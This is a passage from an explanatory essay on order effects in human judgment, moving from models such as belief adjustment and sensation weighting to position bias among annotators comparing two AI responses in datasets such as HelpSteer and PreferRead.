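$\alpha$ measures how sensitive the person is to negative evidence and $\beta$ how sensitive they are to positive evidence, each from 0 (not at all) to 1. A high opinion has further to fall and less room to rise than a low one, so negative evidence lowers it more and positive evidence raises it less. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) calls this a contrast or surprise effect.

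In the simplest version, $R$ is zero, evidence for guilt has a positive value and evidence against it has a negative one. Suppose a juror's opinion starts at 0.5 and the juror is fully sensitive to both kinds of evidence, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1. A prosecution witness has a value of +0.4 and a defence witness −0.4. If the prosecution witness speaks first, the juror's opinion rises by 0.5 × 0.4 to 0.70. The defence witness then lowers it by 0.70 × 0.4 to 0.42.

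| Order of witnesses | Opinion after the first | Opinion after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution, then defence | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Defence, then prosecution | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The second witness has more influence in both orders, which is a recency effect. If both witnesses support the prosecution, order makes no difference. A witness worth +0.4 closes 40% of the remaining gap to certainty and one worth +0.2 closes 20%, so the juror ends at 0.76 whichever speaks first.

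*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports an experiment that supports the prediction for mixed evidence. Recency effects appeared when the pieces of evidence conflicted, and were larger when the pieces were further apart in value. Training people to understand the task did not remove these effects. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies the same model to auditors, who also receive evidence piece by piece.

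In another version, $R$ is the person's current opinion, so each new item pulls the opinion towards its own value. White and colleagues say this version suits estimates on a scale with no negative values. In this version, order can matter even if all the evidence is good. With the same starting point and sensitivities, items worth 0.9 and then 0.6 leave an opinion of 0.63, while the reverse order leaves 0.71. The weaker item lowers the opinion if it comes second, because its value is below the opinion formed after the first item.

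These calculations all assume that the person updates after every piece. If they form an opinion only at the end, one version of the model treats the first piece as a starting point and adjusts it once for everything else:

$$S_k = s(x_1) + w_k\,[\,s(x_2, \dots, x_k) - R\,]$$

Suppose the first piece is worth 0.8 and the second 0.2, and the person compares the second with the first, giving the difference a weight of 0.3. The final opinion is 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.62. In the opposite order it is 0.38, although an even-handed judge would reach 0.5 both times. A weight below one half gives the first piece more influence (primacy), and a weight above one half gives the second more (recency).

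The model therefore tends to predict recency when people judge step by step, and it can predict primacy when they judge once at the end. If attention fades, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shrink along the sequence, which can weaken recency or turn it into primacy. White and colleagues report that Hogarth and Einhorn's review of earlier experiments linked more complex tasks to recency.

The students in Dreben and colleagues' study fit this pattern well. Those who rated at every step showed recency, and those who rated once showed slight primacy. Contests and tastings fit it less well. The wine tasting, the Bake Off and New Wave match it, but in the Japanese comedy contest the first act had an advantage despite step-by-step voting, and at Eurovision late songs had an advantage even when juries scored at the end.

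The record may be mixed partly because the model describes several pieces of evidence about one question, whereas judging ten singers means answering a separate question about each. White and colleagues' own research concerns separate items. In their earlier experiments, people saw two unrelated items, such as smartphone advertisements, one appealing and the other not. People who had rated the first item gave the second a more extreme rating than people who had only looked at the first. For example, a bad advertisement shown after a good one got a lower rating if people had already rated the good one.

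The researchers found similar results in workplace surveys with 868 people. Giving a score can therefore change the next score, even when people see the same things in the same order. An earlier analysis concluded that the belief-adjustment model could not predict this. White and colleagues produced a version that can, but they acknowledge that its settings are too flexible. Because this version could also fit many other results, its fit to these results is only weak evidence for it.

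### Sensation weighting

In 1860 the psychologist Gustav Fechner noticed that when people compare two things in succession, they tend to overestimate one of them. Researchers have since found the effect with weights, tones and lines. In Hellström's model of the effect, people mix each impression with a reference level, their sense of what is normal in that setting, before they compare the two. They may use different proportions for the first impression and the second.

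$$d = k\,\{[s_1\psi_1 + (1-s_1)\psi_r] - [s_2\psi_2 + (1-s_2)\psi_r]\}$$

$\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are the person's impressions of the first and second items, and $\psi_r$ is the reference level. $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the weights on the two impressions, and $k$ sets the scale. A positive $d$ means that the first item seems stronger or better, and a negative $d$ means that the second does. If the two items are identical, so that both impressions equal $\psi$, the equation reduces to

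$$d = k\,(s_1 - s_2)(\psi - \psi_r)$$

The direction of the order effect depends on which impression has the larger weight and on whether the items are above or below the reference level. The table shows the result for two identical pieces of music when the reference level is 5 and $k$ is 1.

| Weights on first and second | Both pieces pleasant (8) | Both pieces unpleasant (2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | −0.6, second seems better | +0.6, first seems better |
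| 0.8 and 0.6 | +0.6, first seems better | −0.6, second seems better |

In the top row, the memory of the first piece has drifted towards the ordinary. That makes a pleasant piece seem less pleasant and an unpleasant one less unpleasant. Hellström thinks this drift is useful because an average value is a sensible replacement for the part of an impression that memory has lost, and it helps people tell items apart.

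In 1967, Koh played people pairs of musical excerpts six seconds apart and found the pattern in the top row. Listeners tended to prefer the second of two pleasant excerpts and the first of two unpleasant ones. Hellström tested the model with colours and sounds. In one experiment, 32 students chose between patterns that flashed on a screen for a tenth of a second each. In another, 30 people chose between seven-note jingles. The second item had significantly more weight in both experiments.

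This did not give the second item a clear advantage overall. People slightly preferred it in both experiments, but the difference could be due to chance. The lack of a clear advantage is consistent with the model, in which a heavier weight helps attractive items and hurts unattractive ones, so averaging over both kinds can hide most of the effect.

Sensation weighting makes many of the same predictions as direction of comparison. In both, the item with more influence gains if it is good and loses if it is bad. The main difference is that sensation weighting doesn't need unique features, so it can predict an order effect between identical items. Hellström also uses it to explain the results for sports and teachers, suggesting that the students gave the second-named alternative more weight, and that they found sports attractive and teachers less so.

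However, Englund and Hellström's word pairs required the opposite weights. The word the sentence started from had more influence, so people preferred the first of two pleasant things. The equation can describe this equally well but doesn't explain why the weights change. Researchers have to estimate the weights from people's choices or find another reason to expect one item to weigh more.

Mantonakis and colleagues gave each taster identical wines, and they say all the wines in the study tasted good. Tasters had to remember the first wine while they drank the second. If memory loss reduced the first wine's weight, people who tasted only two wines should have favored the second, but about 70% of them chose the first. Hellström's earlier work on loudness did find a heavier weight for the first item, but it used brief sounds and much shorter gaps than the wine tasting. Sensation weighting may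 still have affected the wine tasters' choices, with settling or distortion outweighing it.

The model fits the 1972 review of food tests better. In that review, the second food was preferred more often than the first when people liked most of the foods. The model also fits the advantage of late skaters, since nearly every performance at a championship is good. It does not explain why Eurovision's opening song does well, and neither do calibration and direction of comparison.

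### What each cause needs

The causes operate under different conditions, so the design of a judging task can weaken some of them or rule them out.

| Cause | What it needs | Which items gain |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of comparison | Items with unique features, and a reason to start from one of them, such as its being newer or the wording of the question | The item people start from if its unique features are good, the other if they are bad |
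| Calibration | A rating scale, uncertainty about standards, and more items to come | Weak items early, strong items late |
| Fading attention | A sequence long or demanding enough to tire the judge | Early items if tired judges miss strengths, late items if they miss mistakes |
| Settling | A choice in which the judge can keep an early item, and no clear reason to switch | Early items |
| Distortion | An early favourite, and information that is open to interpretation | The early favourite, often the first item |
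| Belief adjustment | Several pieces of evidence about one question | Late evidence if it is mixed and the judge updates at each step, often early evidence if the judge decides once at the end |
| Sensation weighting | Two items compared on one quality, with unequal weights, for instance because the memory of the first has faded | The item with more weight if both are good, the other if both are bad |

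## How people read and choose between two AI responses

Some causes of order effects favour the first of two responses and others favour the second, so researchers can't predict from theory alone which one annotators will prefer. They have to count how often annotators choose each. NVIDIA and a few research groups have published these counts, and some have also tracked how people read the responses before choosing.

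### The second response in NVIDIA's data

In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference data, Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%. The rest had no winner because the annotators disagreed. Among the 7,118 tasks with a winner, Response 2 won 53.3%. If the responses in the two positions were equally good and order made no difference, that share would typically differ from 50% by only 0.6 percentage points, so the 3.3-point difference is small but not due to chance. It equals an advantage of about 0.13 units on the Bradley–Terry scale, compared with 0.44 for the first of two chewing gums.

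Most of the preference for Response 2 comes from tasks where annotators saw little difference. They rated Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 "slightly better" in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 points of the 5.1-point overall gap. Response 2 won 55.6% of these slight preferences but only 51.6% of the stronger ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest either a recency effect or a surplus of stronger models among the second responses. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes how NVIDIA collected the responses, reports that the two responses to a prompt always came from different sources, so such a surplus is possible. The sources included three generations of NVIDIA's own models, the open model Mixtral and human writers, and they probably differed in quality.

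A moderate imbalance in which source wrote the second response would be enough to produce the lean toward Response 2. Suppose every pair has a stronger and a weaker source, and the stronger one wins 65% of the time. If the stronger source wrote the second response in 61% of pairs, Response 2 would win 53.3% overall (0.61 × 65% + 0.39 × 35%). Tossing a coin for each pair would almost never produce a 61–39 split over 7,118 pairs, so this explanation works only if something systematic affected how NVIDIA filled the two positions.

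A recency effect and a surplus of strong second responses would both add wins for Response 2, so total wins by position can't distinguish between them. A researcher would need to know which model wrote each response and compare the same two models in both orders. If one model beats the other more often when its response comes second than when it comes first, the difference in strength between the models can't be the reason.

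The large share of slight verdicts is a weak sign of a recency effect, because stronger models should also win more of the clear victories, whereas an order effect would mostly affect close calls. Annotators also scored each response separately before choosing, and Response 2 had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for Response 1. This gap doesn't help decide between the two explanations, since it would appear if the second responses were better or if annotators scored more generously as they went.

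### Later datasets and public votes

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is over four times as large. More than 6,400 annotators judged responses from 17 models. Their verdicts run from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), so a positive average means annotators leaned towards Response 2. The margins of error in the table are calculated from the reported standard deviations.

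| Data | Pairs | Average response length (characters) | Average verdict | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 1,483 | +0.065 | 0.035 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all | 40,476 | 1,695 | −0.003 | 0.019 |
| General | 18,638 | 1,734 | +0.030 | 0.029 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 1,700 | +0.023 | 0.057 |
| Code | 8,857 | 2,101 | −0.128 | 0.040 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | 1,157 | +0.042 | 0.037 |

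Annotators favoured Response 1 for code and leaned slightly towards Response 2 for everything else, so the overall average is almost exactly zero. The lean for code was twice as large as the lean towards Response 2 in the older data. If the surplus verdicts were typically "better" rather than "slightly better" or "much better", Response 1 led by about six percentage points for code.

The preference for the second response reverses for code, so a recency effect that applied to all annotation would not explain it. Two other explanations fit the averages. The models may have been unevenly distributed between the two positions, perhaps differently for each type of task, or programmers may compare responses differently, for instance by keeping the first solution that seems to work.

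In the newer paper, Wang and colleagues call the position bias low because the average verdict is small relative to the standard deviation. This test is lenient because the standard deviation mainly reflects how much better one response is than the other, and it is large in any dataset with many clear winners. The older data also pass it, although Response 2 won 53.3% of the decisive tasks.

Public voting sites have collected far more choices. On LMArena, people put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announced the release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, each with a record of whether the voter chose model A or model B, called a tie, or rejected both. The announcement analyses topics, languages and changes in the models' scores, but doesn't count wins by position.

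Such a count should use only the first vote in each session, about 70% of the total. When a response wins, the site passes it to the next two models as context, so later votes are not independent of earlier ones. If half of the roughly 98,000 first votes had a winner, the margin of error would be under half a percentage point. The result would still mean little unless the site assigned models to positions at random.

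Scale AI runs a similar comparison inside its own chat application, where people vote for the left response, the right one, both or neither. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), Scale AI says it will keep the votes private, so outsiders can't count them. According to the report, the left response won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the right one, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If about 13% of the votes in each group were ties, these figures would fit voters with no preference for either side, but the two percentages alone can't rule out a small preference. The effect of such a large difference in length is many times greater than NVIDIA's lean towards Response 2.

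The interface can also make one position easier to choose. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 11,604 votes from programmers who saw two code suggestions, one above the other. Programmers pressed Tab to accept the top suggestion and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. They took a median of seven seconds to vote. The researchers randomised the positions, so the easier key press could not favour a particular model, but it could still favour the top suggestion.

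### Random sides and no lean

For their dataset, PreferRead, De Langis and colleagues recruited 300 people online to judge ten pairs of responses each. They placed the responses on the left or right at random and blurred the text, which people revealed with the mouse as they read. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The researchers dropped the 1.9% of trials in which someone read less than a tenth of the words, which left about 2,940 trials.

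They found no lean towards either side, with a chi-square of 0.29 and a p-value of 0.593. The chi-square shows how even the split was:

$$\text{distance from 50\%} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.29}{2940}} \approx 0.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The choices therefore split about 50.5% to 49.5%, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points if the trials were independent. The chi-square doesn't show which response people chose more often, but even if it was the second, its true share is unlikely to exceed 52.3%.

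NVIDIA's 53.3% is outside that range. A gap this large between the two results would occur by chance at most about one time in 90, so the difference is probably real. The simplest explanation is that PreferRead's random assignment gave both sides equally good responses, while NVIDIA's procedure may not have. But the studies also used different annotators, instructions and interfaces.

The two figures also measure different things. PreferRead's covers individual choices, while NVIDIA's covers only tasks where the three most similar verdicts all favoured the same response. When those verdicts split two to one, NVIDIA either recorded no preference or dropped the task. This rule removes most toss-ups, where order should matter most, but it exaggerates any lean in the tasks that remain. If each of three annotators has a 51% chance of picking the second response, 53% of their unanimous verdicts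 will favour it. These effects work in opposite directions, so the difference between 53.3% and 50.5% is only a rough guide.

With positions randomised, PreferRead's annotators chose each side almost equally often, even though many pairs were close calls. Annotators often disagreed with each other and matched the preference recorded in the original dataset only 59% of the time, so a general tendency to favour one side should have been visible. The data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* also had random positions and an almost even split.

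### Two answers on a forum page

An experiment with forum answers had a very different result. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) paid online workers to pick the most correct answer to each of ten questions about English. The questions came from Stack Exchange, a group of websites where people answer each other's questions and vote for the best answers. Each question came with either its two or its eight oldest answers, in random order.

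When workers chose between two answers without vote counts, they picked the second significantly more often (p < 0.000001). They made 913 such choices, which implies that at least 58% went to the second answer. When they chose among eight answers, they favoured those near the top.

This is the opposite of what the model of favourites and challengers predicts for wine, where the first sample does best in short sequences and the last in long ones. Burghardt and colleagues do not explain the two-answer result. They suggest that people who face more text put less effort into judging each answer, which may explain why the top answers did better in the longer lists.

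Almost all the workers moved down the page, so they had normally read the last answer most recently. Readers of side-by-side responses have less reason to follow a fixed order. This may be why the forum experiment found a recency effect and PreferRead did not, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. For example, people rather than AI wrote the forum answers, and the forum workers had to choose the most correct answer instead of the most helpful one.

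| Data | Choices or agreed verdicts | Random positions | Share for the second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | 7,118 | Uncertain | 53.3% |
| PreferRead (de Langis and colleagues) | About 2,940 | Yes | 49.5% or 50.5% |
| Forum answers (Burghardt and colleagues) | 913 | Yes | At least 58% |

Other workers saw a vote count beside each answer. The counts were random, but the page put the answer with the higher count on top, as Stack Exchange does. When shown two answers, 58% of these workers chose the top one. They may have assumed that the website had sorted the answers by quality. Annotators normally see no votes, so the version without vote counts is the better guide to their behaviour.

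The researchers also studied real votes on Stack Exchange. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest. After that, it listed them in random order. On its largest forum, Stack Overflow, voters were up to 30% more likely to choose the older of two tied answers when the site always listed it first. With 15 answers on the page, the older answer got about 45% of the votes, compared with 35% under random order. The advantage grew with the number of answers, so the finding applies more to long lists than to pairs. An earlier study of the same change, which pooled all the votes, found no significant effect.

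### What annotators read again and what they skip

The forum experiment also recorded how long workers kept the mouse over each answer. They tended to choose the answers where the mouse stayed longest, but without vote counts they spent about equal time on every position. Attention therefore doesn't explain why they chose the last of two answers more often. Mouse time is also an imperfect measure of reading. In 40% of the questions with eight answers, the mouse had barely touched the answer the worker chose, perhaps because people scrolled with the wheel while they read.

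PreferRead's blurred text reduces this problem because annotators had to point at a word to read it. They reread the response they chose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. Rereading a response may make annotators more likely to choose it, or they may only be making a final check of the one they already prefer.

If annotators reread mostly to check their favourite before choosing, they should do it mainly when they prefer the response they read first. An annotator who reads the left response and then the right has to go back to check the left, but has just seen the right and has little reason to reread it. If rereading instead helps a response win, responses that get a second reading should win more often whichever one came first. De Langis and colleagues recorded each annotator's full path, so their public data could help to test this. Their published test compares left with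 right and doesn't measure whether the response people read first has an advantage.

In 18% of trials, annotators went back and forth between the two responses. This was more common among annotators who disagreed with each other, probably because pairs that are close in quality cause both hesitation and disagreement. Rereading in general, however, was more common among annotators who agreed. Annotators didn't reread more when the two responses were similar in meaning, but similarity in meaning doesn't determine how close two responses are in quality.

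Annotators rarely skipped words at the start of a response, but skipped more and more towards the end. They skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected, compared with 16 in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues think annotators often recognise the worse response partway through and then stop reading it closely.

But skipping can also affect the decision. Suppose a response opens with a clumsy sentence and ends with the only correct solution. An annotator who stops reading halfway will reject it without seeing the solution, and the early impression will seem to have been right. Skipping can result from the first impression and also prevent the annotator from correcting it. Researchers could measure how often this happens by moving an important sentence from the end of a response to the beginning and checking whether the choice changes. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking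 annotators comprehension questions about the later parts, which would encourage them to finish.

### Gaze and mouse in side-by-side chats

Chang and colleagues studied a more natural setting, in which people chose a topic, asked their own questions and compared two chatbots' answers side by side. A webcam estimated where they were looking ten times a second, while the website recorded the mouse. The data include 695 of these comparisons.

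On average, people moved through the left response faster than the right. They may have skimmed the left one, but reading order could also explain the difference. The researchers put each session on a single timeline and averaged people's progress through each response. If most people started on the left, they would reach the end of the left response sooner even if they read both at the same speed. The result is therefore weak evidence that people read the response on the right more carefully.

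People were also more likely to prefer the right-hand response if they had read further into it. Chang and colleagues suggest that people finish a response because they like it. As with skipping in PreferRead, the effect may also run the other way, with people liking a response more because they reached its best part.

A program that used gaze and mouse records predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy, compared with about 55% for programs that used only the text. The 64% is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the program. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. Reading behaviour clearly contains information about preference, but these results don't show whether it influences the choice or results from it, since a program could predict the choice equally well in either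 case.

Webcams are poorly suited to studying reading in detail. De Langis and colleagues chose mouse tracking because ordinary webcams have too low a frame rate and too little precision to follow the small, quick movements eyes make along a line of text. Chang and colleagues used webcams but compensated with large type and wide line spacing. They required only 70% calibration accuracy, as a compromise between the quality and the amount of data.

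People seemed to focus on the opening words of the right response but on the top middle of the left one. Both places are closer to the centre of the screen than the opening words of the left response are. Some of the difference between the two sides could also come from errors in the gaze estimates, if the software tended to place people's gaze too near the centre.

In the mouse recordings, mouse and gaze were only weakly related for short responses, since people can read a short text without moving the mouse. For longer responses, people had to point at the text box to scroll, so the mouse followed their gaze much more closely. The 695 comparisons are also less varied than they might seem, because 27 people did 80% of the study's tasks.

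### Annotators who don't notice a swap

Researchers can also ask annotators what drove their choices, and NVIDIA's annotators wrote down their reasons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how far such explanations can be trusted. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, they saw a response under a heading that identified it as their choice, and had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

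In 91% of the 200 swaps, participants didn't say anything was wrong. One participant preferred an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page swapped in the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this choice blindness, and they first found it with photographs of faces, where 87% of swaps went unnoticed.

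The 91% probably overstates how often people were unaware. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the explanation clearly said that the wrong response was shown, so a complaint about its quality didn't count. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them described the trick afterwards even though they had never objected during the task. Others gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they may have remembered it without realising that the text had changed. People may also have assumed that the website was right, since it showed them only one response and no label.

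The experiment shows that a convincing explanation is poor evidence of why an annotator chose a response. If people can justify a response they rejected, they can also justify one they chose because of its position. The experiment doesn't measure an order effect, though, and someone can have a good reason for a choice and still fail to notice, a moment later, that the text is different.

Wu describes a demonstration by Nisbett and Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They attributed their choices to differences in quality that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position.

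Wu also swapped the winner and loser in some training pairs to measure the damage to reward models. Swapping a random 10% of pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 30% did much more harm when Wu chose the closest pairs instead of the clearest ones. In the smaller of two reward models, swapping the closest pairs reversed 40% of the preferences learned from clean data, compared with 23% for the clearest pairs.

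Order should also matter most in close pairs, so experiments with random errors may understate the harm from order effects. But real order effects probably change far fewer verdicts than Wu did. Even if order explained NVIDIA's entire lean toward Response 2, Response 2 would gain, on net, only about 3% of the decisive verdicts that would otherwise have gone to Response 1.

### The missing evidence on long responses

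PreferRead is the best evidence that position makes little difference to annotators, but its responses were short. The chosen ones averaged 142 words and the rejected ones 130, and none was longer than 338. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the original items to avoid tiring people. The responses in Wu's study were even shorter, at 50 to 500 characters, or fewer than 100 words.

Annotators in PreferRead spent about a third of a second per word, or roughly a minute and a half on both responses. At that speed, two 1,000-word responses would take more than ten minutes to read, so annotators would finish the second long after reading the start of the first, and many would probably skim one or both. An even split after 90 seconds of reading can't rule out an order effect for responses that long.

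The evidence on longer texts is weak and indirect. Chang and colleagues found that as responses got longer, people spent more of their time on the early parts. In NVIDIA's newer data, annotators leaned towards Response 1 for code, which had the longest responses, and towards Response 2 for languages other than English, which had the shortest. But these tasks also differed in subject and annotators, and perhaps in which models wrote Response 1 and Response 2.

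Better evidence would require counting how often people choose each position when two long responses are placed at random. The 695 comparisons from Chang and colleagues would be too few even if all the responses were long, because the margin of error would be almost four percentage points. The 140,000 LMArena conversations are more promising. Each record includes the winner and the length of the responses, so a researcher could check whether any preference for one position grows as the responses get longer.

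## Which explanations carry over to two long responses

Until someone randomizes the order of two long responses and counts how often people choose the first, the best way to predict order effects is to look at what causes them elsewhere. Some of the causes in contests and tastings don't apply to an annotator's task, and others are weaker there.

| | Contest or tasting | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
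| Number of items | Often 8 to 25 acts, or several drinks | Two responses |
| Can an item's place change the item? | Yes: singers react to rivals, and hot puddings cool | No: the words stay the same |
| Going back to an earlier item | Usually impossible | Possible, because both responses stay on the screen |
| Verdict | Usually a score or a ranking | Often only a choice |

The main alternative explanation for the success of late performers is that they perform better, because they have warmed up, learned from their rivals or benefited from a livelier audience. This doesn't apply when annotators compare two responses, because the text of a response is the same whether it is read first or second. Any order effect must therefore come from the reader.

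### Similar samples and different samples

Causes that depend on taste or smell should drop out too, although one set of experiments complicates this. Biswas, Labrecque and colleagues (2014), in *Making Choices While Smelling, Tasting, and Listening*, gave people two samples in a row, such as drinks, chocolates or scented paper strips, and asked which they liked more. Across their first five experiments, about 69% of 208 people chose the first of two very similar samples. When the samples differed in taste, scent or colour, about 67% of 277 people chose the second. (These totals leave out people who smelled coffee beans between samples.)

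The researchers explain both results through the senses. A second dose of the same flavour has less impact, which helps the first sample. If the flavours differ, this dulling is weaker, and the second sample gains because the memory of the first has faded. There is some support for this in the finding that when people smelled coffee beans between two similar scents, the share who preferred the first scent fell from 71% to 33%, as one would expect if the beans refreshed their sense of smell.

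Another result is harder to explain by people getting used to the scent. When two strips had nearly the same lavender scent but different colours, 66% of people preferred the second. The colour of the paper shouldn't change how quickly people get used to lavender. Perhaps they stayed with the first sample when they had no reason to switch, and noticed what was new about the second when it was clearly different. That explanation doesn't involve the senses, so it could apply to text, but it doesn't explain the effect of the coffee beans.

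Biswas and colleagues also told some people that the two drinks came from different brands, and this made no difference. They conclude that the pattern applies only to sensory differences. But knowing only that two brands differ gives people very little to compare, whereas two AI responses can differ in every paragraph. Researchers could easily check whether annotators favour the first response when the two say almost the same thing and the second when they don't.

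### Five minutes per response

At the pace of PreferRead's annotators, a 900-word response would take about five minutes to read, compared with 25 seconds for each wine sample. By the time an annotator finished the second of two such responses, about ten minutes would have passed since they read the opening of the first, whereas a tasting of two wines lasted about a minute.

The mouse-tracking interface probably slowed the annotators down, and de Langis and colleagues report that some people in a pilot study complained about this. But even if the annotators had worked twice as fast, each response would have taken six times as long as a wine.

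Fading memory can favour either response, depending on whether the responses are good or poor. As in the sensation-weighting model, a partly forgotten item seems closer to average, which hurts good items and helps poor ones. Li and Epley (2009), in *When the best appears to be saved for last*, found this pattern with paintings, *American Idol* auditions, jellybeans and photographs of faces. People tended to choose the last of several good options and the first of several poor ones.

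An annotator who has forgotten the first response can look at it again, which should weaken this effect. But PreferRead counted any return of at least one second as re-reading, which is enough time for about three words at the annotators' usual pace. Even by that measure, they re-read nothing in 46% of trials. Such limited re-reading may do little harm when a response has 140 words, because people can remember most of it. With 900 words, a glance at one paragraph won't remind them of the rest, and they have to scroll to find the right paragraph.

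One experiment suggests that it matters how easily people can go back to earlier items. Hu, Domenech and Pessiglione (2020), in *Order matters*, showed 92 people pictures of foods, films or albums, one at a time in sets of three to six, and asked them to choose a favourite from each set. One group couldn't look at earlier items again. Another could uncover them one by one, which took time, and a third saw them all together before choosing. The best item was more likely to be chosen if it came early.

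The researchers explain this with a model in which people compare each new item with the best so far. After each comparison, the winner seems slightly better than before and the loser slightly worse. The best of six items wins five comparisons if it comes first but only one if it comes last. The model fitted the choices best when going back to earlier items was impossible or costly. Comparing two short responses side by side resembles the condition in which going back was free, while comparing two long ones that need scrolling is closer to the condition in which it was costly.

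However, the model predicts no order effect for a simple pair, because two items allow only one comparison and the better one gets the same boost whether it comes first or second. The boosts could add up only if the annotator compares the responses repeatedly while reading, such as after each paragraph of the second response.

### Tired readers

Attention is likely to fade over ten minutes of reading. Even in short responses, PreferRead's annotators skipped more words towards the end. If attention also falls from one response to the next, readers will read the second less carefully.

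Fading attention could help the second response, because clear formatting and a confident tone are visible at a glance, while a wrong figure in the seventh paragraph takes effort to find. It would hurt a response whose main strength is a careful argument. Fading attention is one of the causes most likely to affect long responses, but which response it favors depends on the material.

The belief-adjustment model also allows an advantage for either response. It fits a preference pair better than a contest because annotators answer a single question, "Which response is better?" The second response should gain if annotators update their opinion as they read, but the first may gain if they decide only at the end.

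### Keeping the first response

Settling always favours the first response. Canic and Pachur put it into a formula that makes it possible to compare annotators with tasters. They call the chance that a person keeps the current favourite regardless of the new option's quality $\pi$. Otherwise, the person weighs the two options' qualities, $Q$:

$$P(\text{second wins}) = (1-\pi)\,\frac{Q_{\text{second}}}{Q_{\text{first}} + Q_{\text{second}}}$$

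If the two are equally good, the fraction is one half, and the first wins with probability $(1+\pi)/2$. The same is true on average for unequal pairs if each option comes first equally often.

Of the wine tasters given two identical wines, 70% chose the first. This implies a $\pi$ of 0.40, meaning that two in five never seriously considered switching. For chewing gum, $\pi$ is about 0.22. In PreferRead, the first response's true share is unlikely to be above 52.3%, so $\pi$ is probably below 0.05, assuming that annotators read the left response first and that no opposite effect offset the settling.

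Settling therefore seems rare when responses are short. It may be more common when they are long, because an annotator who already has an acceptable answer would have to read another 900 words carefully to find a reason to switch. Canic and Pachur suggest that people who know less about a subject are more likely to keep their current favourite. If so, annotators who judge long technical answers outside their field would be the most likely to settle.

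### When annotators also give ratings

Calibration requires a rating scale, so it shouldn't affect an annotator who only chooses between the responses. It could matter when the annotator rates each response before choosing, as in NVIDIA's project. If both responses deserve 5 out of 5, the annotator might give the first a 4, to leave room for something better, and then give the second a 5. An annotator who wants the choice to match the ratings would then choose the second. If both responses are terrible, the first might get a 2, to leave room for something worse, and the second a 1, so the annotator would choose the first.

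Calibration has a limited effect here because the annotator can read both responses before rating either and, after several pairs, knows how good and how bad the responses get. If calibration affects the ratings, the second response's advantage among good pairs should be largest at the start of an annotator's first session and then shrink. Any dataset that records the order of each annotator's tasks would allow this check.

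### Two causes with opposite predictions

Direction of comparison and distortion towards an early favourite both seem to apply well to long responses, but they predict nearly opposite results. For example, two responses to a prompt asking for a week of cheap dinners might both be good, but only the first includes a shopping list and only the second gives cooking times.

If annotators start from the second response, they give its cooking times more weight than the first response's shopping list, which favors the second response. The same starting point favors the first response when both are poor. If the first has absurd prices and the second includes beef for a vegetarian user, annotators give the beef more weight.

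Distortion would affect vaguer passages. If the second response includes the instruction "fry the onions until they look right", a reader could find this relaxed or unhelpful. An annotator who already likes the first response is more likely to find it unhelpful, so a good first response lowers the annotator's opinion of the second. If the first response is poor, the annotator has no favourite yet. They may come to prefer the second after a few paragraphs, and distortion would then make them read the rest of it more favourably.

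| | Both responses good | Both responses poor |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of comparison | Second gains | First gains |
| Distortion | First gains | Little effect, or second gains |

Each has a weakness as an explanation of annotators' choices. Direction of comparison can explain them only if something makes one response the starting point. The wording didn't do this, because NVIDIA's answer options are worded the same way for both responses and PreferRead asked which response was more helpful. When Swedish students compared pairs of words under similarly neutral conditions, with both words in view, the order effect that depended on pleasantness disappeared. With long responses, the annotator can't see everything at once, and the text they are looking at may become the starting point. But an annotator who goes back and forth compares in both directions, which should reduce the effect.

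Distortion doesn't require special wording, and long prose usually has plenty of vague passages where it can occur. But the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments where people received information about the options piece by piece, whereas an annotator reads one whole response and then the other. There is also less scope for distortion when a response is either right or wrong, as with a calculation or a program that the annotator can run.

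Carney and Banaji's experiment doesn't fit either explanation well. Participants associated the first of two options with "better" even when both were convicted criminals. An advantage that is the same for good and bad options looks more like settling or a habit of favouring whatever comes first. But the advantage appeared in a quick sorting task, which is a poor guide to how people judge two responses after ten minutes of reading.

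### How to tell them apart

The second response's overall share of choices can't separate these causes. If the second response wins 54% of the good pairs and 46% of an equal number of poor pairs, its overall share is 50%. An even split like PreferRead's could therefore hide two order effects that cancel out.

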